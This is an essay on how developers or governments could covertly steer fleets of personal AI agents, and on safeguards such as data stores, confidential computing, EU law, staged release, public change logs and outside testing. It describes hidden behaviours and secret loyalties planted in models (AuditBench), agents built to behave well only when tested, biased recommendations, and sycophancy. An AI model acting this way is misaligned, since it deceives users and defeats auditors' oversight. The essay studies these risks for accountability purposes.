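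A government could order a developer to steer its fleet of personal agents, though there appear to be no public reports of this happening. An open model on the user's own computer would offer some protection because the developer could not change it remotely, but it would still contain any bias the developer had trained into it before release.

### Rivals, users, staff and detection

Competition may limit how long a developer could steer its users. Muse, dots and Grok Bot are rivals, and someone who learned that Muse favoured certain shops could move to a dot. If several developers were of similar size, each would also be on both sides of fewer deals than a single dominant developer would. But customers can only respond to faults they notice, and the people with weaker agents in Project Deal mostly didn't notice. Rivals may also have the same motive to steer users, because if commissions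 make agents cheaper, a company that refuses them has to charge its users more.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that switching agents becomes harder as an agent learns about its user, because a new one starts without years of history with that person. The difficulty depends partly on how the developer stores what the agent has learned, since a user can take a written profile to a new product but generally can't take a private adapter. Amazon's block also shows that a new agent may lack access to the sites its user needs.

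Staff could refuse to build a bias into the agents, or could expose it. Meta employees have already described Muse's faults to colleagues and journalists. But xAI blamed a single employee for the instruction about Musk and Trump, which suggests that changing a system prompt may not require many people's cooperation. Davidson and his co-authors expect staff to become a weaker safeguard as AI systems do more of the work inside AI companies, because fewer people would have to know about the bias.

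Outsiders can check a published system prompt but not the weights, and asking the model may not help. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built AuditBench, a set of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 worrying hidden behaviours, including secret loyalty to a country. Asking the models directly does not reveal the behaviour. Because the researchers know which behaviour each model has, they can test which investigation methods find it.

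Even imperfect detection could deter a company that only wants money. A leaked memo about a bias in its agents worth $40 million a month could cost a company like Meta far more in lost users and lawsuits. The risk of detection is a weaker deterrent for a government, which would not bear those losses, or for an insider who had secretly made the model loyal to someone else.

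## Technical and legal limits on the developer

Rivals, staff and the fear of exposure restrain a developer only if somebody notices what it has done. Technical measures can prevent the developer from accessing a user's data, but the developer still chooses the model that processes it. European law gives people rights over their personal data, while American state laws on AI developers deal mainly with catastrophes. None of these laws clearly requires an outsider to check whether an update has slightly biased millions of agents.

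### Data stores that the user controls

In *Building Trustworthy AI Agents*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) proposes keeping a person's data in a store separate from the AI systems that use it. When Ruth's agent planned a dinner, it would request her friends' dietary needs and her budget from the store. The store would check her rules, release those records and log the request. Any model she chose could use the same store, so she would have to correct the mistake about Leeds only once.

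Schneier also wants others, such as a bank considering a loan, to be able to verify that the store's data is accurate. The store should be protected against outsiders who try to change records as well as those who try to read them. Protection against changes would help prevent a stranger's email from being saved in memory as Ruth's own preference.

The store gives much less protection after it releases a record, because the record then enters a model's context on the developer's servers. Schneier argues that an AI system can't easily manipulate people who can see and correct the data it uses. That seems optimistic, since noticing the personalised arguments did not protect people in the investment experiment. Mark Thompson, who commented on the essay, pointed out that if the agent decides which records a task needs, a model that sometimes makes mistakes is enforcing the access rules. Ordinary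 software would have to enforce them instead.

Schneier works on a store of this kind at Inrupt, which builds on Solid, Tim Berners-Lee's system for letting people hold their own data. No mass-market personal agent appears to use such a store.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing hides data from the company that operates the computer. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the operator cannot read. Before Ruth's phone sends any data, it also needs evidence that the machine is running the promised program and not a version that copies her messages. The system therefore calculates a measurement,

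m = H(program, settings)

where H is a hash function, which turns any file into a short code that changes if the file does. The processor signs m with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. The phone sends the data only if the signature is valid and m matches the value for the approved program. Engineers call this check attestation.

Meta already uses the method in WhatsApp. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system that summarises unread messages without letting the company read them. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that the firm's audit before launch found 28 issues, eight of them serious. One issue was that the system loaded some settings after calculating m. A malicious employee could have used those settings to load code that recorded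 every message, and the phone would still have received the right value of m.

In another case, the signed measurement did not include a fresh random number from the phone, so an attacker who broke into one machine could have reused its proof indefinitely on a fake server. Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues before launch, partly fixed four, and chose to leave the other eight, which were minor. The auditors concluded that the approach can work, although it does not fully protect against someone with physical access to the processor.

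Meta has since used confidential computing for Incognito Chat, a private way to talk to its assistant. According to Barczentewicz's *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, outside verification of that system is still partial. Incognito Chat is also an easier case than a personal agent because it is stateless, meaning it keeps nothing between requests. Ruth's agent has to keep years of records and send some of them to restaurants and shops.

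### Whether Meta has delivered Muse's encryption

In September 2026, Meta promised to introduce Muse Confidential VM "later this year". It would encrypt the user's whole virtual machine, including conversations, with a key that only the user holds. According to *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026), the option was still to come on 25 September. Muse launched in the European Union on 7 December, and GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026) describes only the standard virtual machine. Meta appears not to have announced the confidential version's release by then, though it had until the end of the month to keep its promise.

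For now, Muse's users depend on Meta's policies to keep the company out of their data. On the standard machine, the setting that lets Meta train models on a user's conversations is on by default. Meta says it excludes interactions containing private messages, such as emails. That should keep Dana's message about her job search out of a future model, but it would not remove the message from the notes of Ruth's agent.

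The encryption would also have to cover the computers that run the model. Sheasha writes that some data leaves the user's machine so that the model can process it. If that data went to ordinary servers, Meta could read part of Ruth's records whenever her agent used the model. WhatsApp's system avoids this with Nvidia processors that support confidential computing.

### Why hiding the data does not protect the model

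Encryption can stop the developer from reading Ruth's data in the agent's context, but the developer still chooses the agent's weights and writes its standing instructions. It could use these to raise a restaurant chain's share of bookings from 10 to 11 per cent without knowing anything about any user.

The developer could even target people whose data it can't see. Suppose it trains the model to recommend a certain bank to anyone who worries about debt. The model processes Ruth's messages inside the encrypted machine, detects that she is worried about debt and recommends the bank. The developer never learns that she was a target. A hidden loyalty could work the same way.

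Encryption also does not change how the developer earns money. Fried quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying that Meta expects to profit from Muse by "taking a small fee from transactions". If the fee varied between shops, Meta would have a reason to favour those that paid more, even if it could not read anyone's chats.

Encryption can also make a bad update harder to investigate, because the developer's staff can't read the conversations in which it caused harm. Barczentewicz recognises that confidential computing makes human review harder, but thinks Meta was right to accept this for Incognito Chat. It is less clear that a developer should accept it for an agent that can spend money.

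Attestation could still limit how a developer changes its users' agents. If the attested measurement covered the model's weights and instructions, and every phone accepted only measurements on a public list, the developer could not secretly give one user a different model from another's, because every change would have to appear on the list. Outsiders would know when the model changed, but would have to test it to find out what had changed.

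### Adapters that stay on the device

Another way to hide data from the developer is to run the agent on the user's own device. For example, users can download Meta's Muse Glimmer model, but it needs about 24 to 32 gigabytes of available memory, according to The Irish Times' *Will the world trust Zuckerberg on personalised AI* (2026). The newspaper's columnist could not run it on the laptop used to write the article. NVIDIA offers software for training LoRA adapters for Muse Glimmer, so someone with suitable hardware could make a private adapter at home.

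Phones have less memory, so the Google method described earlier generates an adapter instead of training one. Augenstein and colleagues run every step that uses personal data on the phone. Google would first train the hypernetwork that generates the adapter on other people's data, which gives the developer some influence over the result. The hypernetwork learns a limited set of building blocks for adapters, and a user's data determines only how the phone combines them. If the developer left out a building block that an unusual user needed, the phone could not create it from the user's data.

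A local model keeps documents off the developer's servers but, like any open model, retains the biases in its original weights. The user may also have to install security fixes, and The Irish Times warns that a hacker could use the agent to reach documents stored on the device. Muse and dots still run mainly in the cloud.

### Moving an agent to a rival

If users could take what their agents have learned to another company, they would have less reason to stay with one they distrusted. A written profile is easy to move because any language model can read it.

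An adapter is much harder to move. It adds BAx to the output of a particular matrix W in one model, and it works because training fitted A and B to what the numbers in x represent in that model. In a simplified case, the first number in x might be high for invitations in one model and for questions about food in another. An adapter that kept Ruth's invitations short could then affect the wrong requests. If the two models' matrices have different sizes, the calculation can't run.

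A right to move the history that trained her adapter would help Ruth more than a right to copy the adapter. A new company could train another adapter on her messages and ratings, or generate one from her profile.

Article 20 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people part of this right. A user can obtain a machine-readable copy of data they provided to a company, if the company processes it automatically under a contract or with the user's consent. European regulators' 2017 guidelines count records of the user's activity as data the user provided, but not conclusions the company drew from them. Ruth could take her messages and ratings, but Article 20 would not cover an inferred goal and probably would not cover an adapter. She could use her separate right of access to see the inferences.

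Schneier would go further and put inferred preferences, and perhaps even personal weights, in the user's data store. Companies would also need common formats and permissions. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* argues that useful agents require a major advance in standards for memory and access to data. Portability would help users little, though, if every rival took commissions and favoured the shops that paid most.

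### European law on profiling, deletion and manipulation

Muse's arrival in the EU makes it subject to several laws that give people more protection than the product's settings do. The GDPR protects anyone whose personal data a company processes, including people without an account. If Dana lived in the EU, she could therefore ask Meta directly to erase what it holds about her. But she would first have to suspect that Ruth's agent had a page on her, and Meta might be unable to find that page if only Ruth held the encryption key.

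The right to deletion has exceptions, but it can extend to inferences and possibly to weights. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A regulator could order a company to delete a model it had trained unlawfully. An adapter trained on Ruth's emails would probably count as her personal data. The company's obligations are less certain when her emails have had a small effect on weights that all users share.

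Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers profiling, restricts only decisions that software makes alone and that have legal effects or affect someone just as significantly, such as refusing a loan. It allows such decisions with the person's explicit consent or when a contract requires them. An agent's choice of restaurant would fall outside the rule, as would a tiny shift across a million such choices.

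Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A false claim that a hotel has one room left is deceptive, but a regulator might not consider the cost of one weekend a significant harm. The law recognises harm to groups and harm that builds up over time, so a regulator could try to add up the losses of all an agent's users, though this argument appears to be untested.

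The AI Act's rules for the most capable general models come closest to covering fleet risks, since they require developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary way to meet those duties, lists harmful manipulation of large populations through personalised targeting as a systemic risk. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code. Meta refused, but must still meet the law's requirements another way. A developer following the code would have reason to test for political persuasion across its fleet, but might not treat its agents' preference for one shop as a systemic risk.

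### Proposed duties of loyalty

A duty of loyalty would require a company to put its users' interests ahead of its own, as a lawyer must for a client. The Data Care Act, a bill that American senators have introduced several times since 2018 but Congress has not passed, would create such a duty for online services. It would ban a service from using identifying data to benefit itself at a user's expense if this would cause foreseeable material harm or be unexpected and highly offensive.

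The bill would apply if Meta used Ruth's private messages to sell her a bad loan. It might not apply if the developer trained all its agents to concede quickly when negotiating purchases, because it could do that without using anyone's data. A duty suited to personal agents would have to cover what the agent recommends and does, as well as how the company uses information.

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen doubt that such duties can work for companies that profit from their users' data. Directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests may conflict with the users'. Subscriptions would reduce that conflict, but Meta expects most people to use Muse's free version, which it hopes to fund through transaction fees. A loyalty rule would at least have to require Meta to disclose those fees and forbid it from choosing shops because of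 them.

### State laws and the White House accord

Tech Policy Press' *Building trust infrastructure for agentic AI* argues that governments have become more aware of safety problems in models, but that the legal system is poorly equipped for agents. Recent American state laws fit that description. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

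| State law | Takes effect | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, and annual independent audits from 2028 |

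California's law focuses on catastrophic risk. The developer must consider events in which a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The incident must also involve particular conduct, such as help with weapons, a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight. If a fault made 4 million agents steal $250 each on the same day, the total would reach the $1 billion threshold. The hypothetical tilt that moves $480 million a year to favoured sellers would fall short of it, and no single purchase would look like an incident.

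SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report could reveal a major change to the weights, but a new line in the system prompt, or a decision to send negotiations to a cheaper model, might not trigger the requirement. Staff who want to expose a small commercial bias may have to rely on other laws, because the act's whistleblower protection focuses on catastrophic dangers and breaches of the act itself.

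The White House accord of September 2026 may lead to outside audits sooner than the Illinois law does. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The accord is voluntary, and it is too early to know whether the auditors will examine changes to personal agents.

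An annual audit could miss a bias that lasted for a few months before an election, because the system can change between audits. OpenAI, for example, changed how it chose models for dots less than two months after launch. To catch such a bias, an auditor would need a record of every change to the weights, instructions, shared lessons and routing between models, and the power to test earlier versions.

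### Staged release

Staged release limits the damage from a bad update and also lets the developer compare users who have the update with those who still have the old version. Suppose an update accidentally raises a restaurant chain's share of bookings from 10 to 11 per cent. The developer would need about 14,700 bookings from each group to have a four in five chance of detecting this with a standard test. If 40,000 agents received the update and each booked 20 dinners a year, they would make about 15,400 bookings in a week, so the developer could probably detect within a week a change that Ruth never could.

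With Muse Confidential VM, the agents would have to send Meta total booking counts without revealing individual bookings. The developer also has to choose the right measurement in advance, which OpenAI failed to do with its sycophantic GPT-4o update. Staged release offers no protection if the developer wants the chain to gain bookings, because the test would only show that the change worked.

### Public logs of changes

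A public log would let outsiders see when a developer changed its agents' instructions or weights. To prevent the developer from rewriting old entries, each one could include a hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, changeₙ)

If the developer altered an old entry, every later hash would change, and anyone with a saved copy of the log would notice. The log could contain the full text of instructions, but for weights it would normally contain only a hash, which identifies the new version without showing how it behaves.

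Users could read Grok's system prompt and found the line about Musk and Trump in it, which is some evidence that publishing instructions helps. But a published prompt is useful only if the agents actually use it. Attestation could check this, and WhatsApp has parts of such a system, including an external log of the machines allowed to process messages. However, Trail of Bits found that outsiders still had difficulty reproducing the exact software to inspect it. Muse's readable instruction files are a weaker substitute because they lack a complete history of changes.

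### Independent tests with sample profiles

Outside testers could create a set of invented users and send the same requests before and after every update. They would vary one fact at a time, such as a user's politics, income or home town, and compare what the agents recommended. PRISK and CIMemories both used invented users, and their results suggest that this can work. But both tested models in research settings, and no independent body appears to test Muse or dots at every update.

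A hidden bias that affects few users would be hard to find. If it affected only one user profile in 10,000, testers choosing profiles at random would need about 30,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of including an affected one. They could improve their chances by concentrating on people whom someone might want to influence, such as undecided voters or officials. Methods that find hidden behaviour in AuditBench's deliberately altered models may miss it in a commercial agent.

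A developer could also make its agents behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen did when it programmed its diesel cars to pollute less during official tests. Short, invented profiles would be fairly easy to distinguish from years of real messages. Testers could make this harder by asking volunteers to donate their records, with other people's names removed. Attestation would let testers confirm that the test accounts used the same weights and instructions as everyone else's, though the model might still detect a test.
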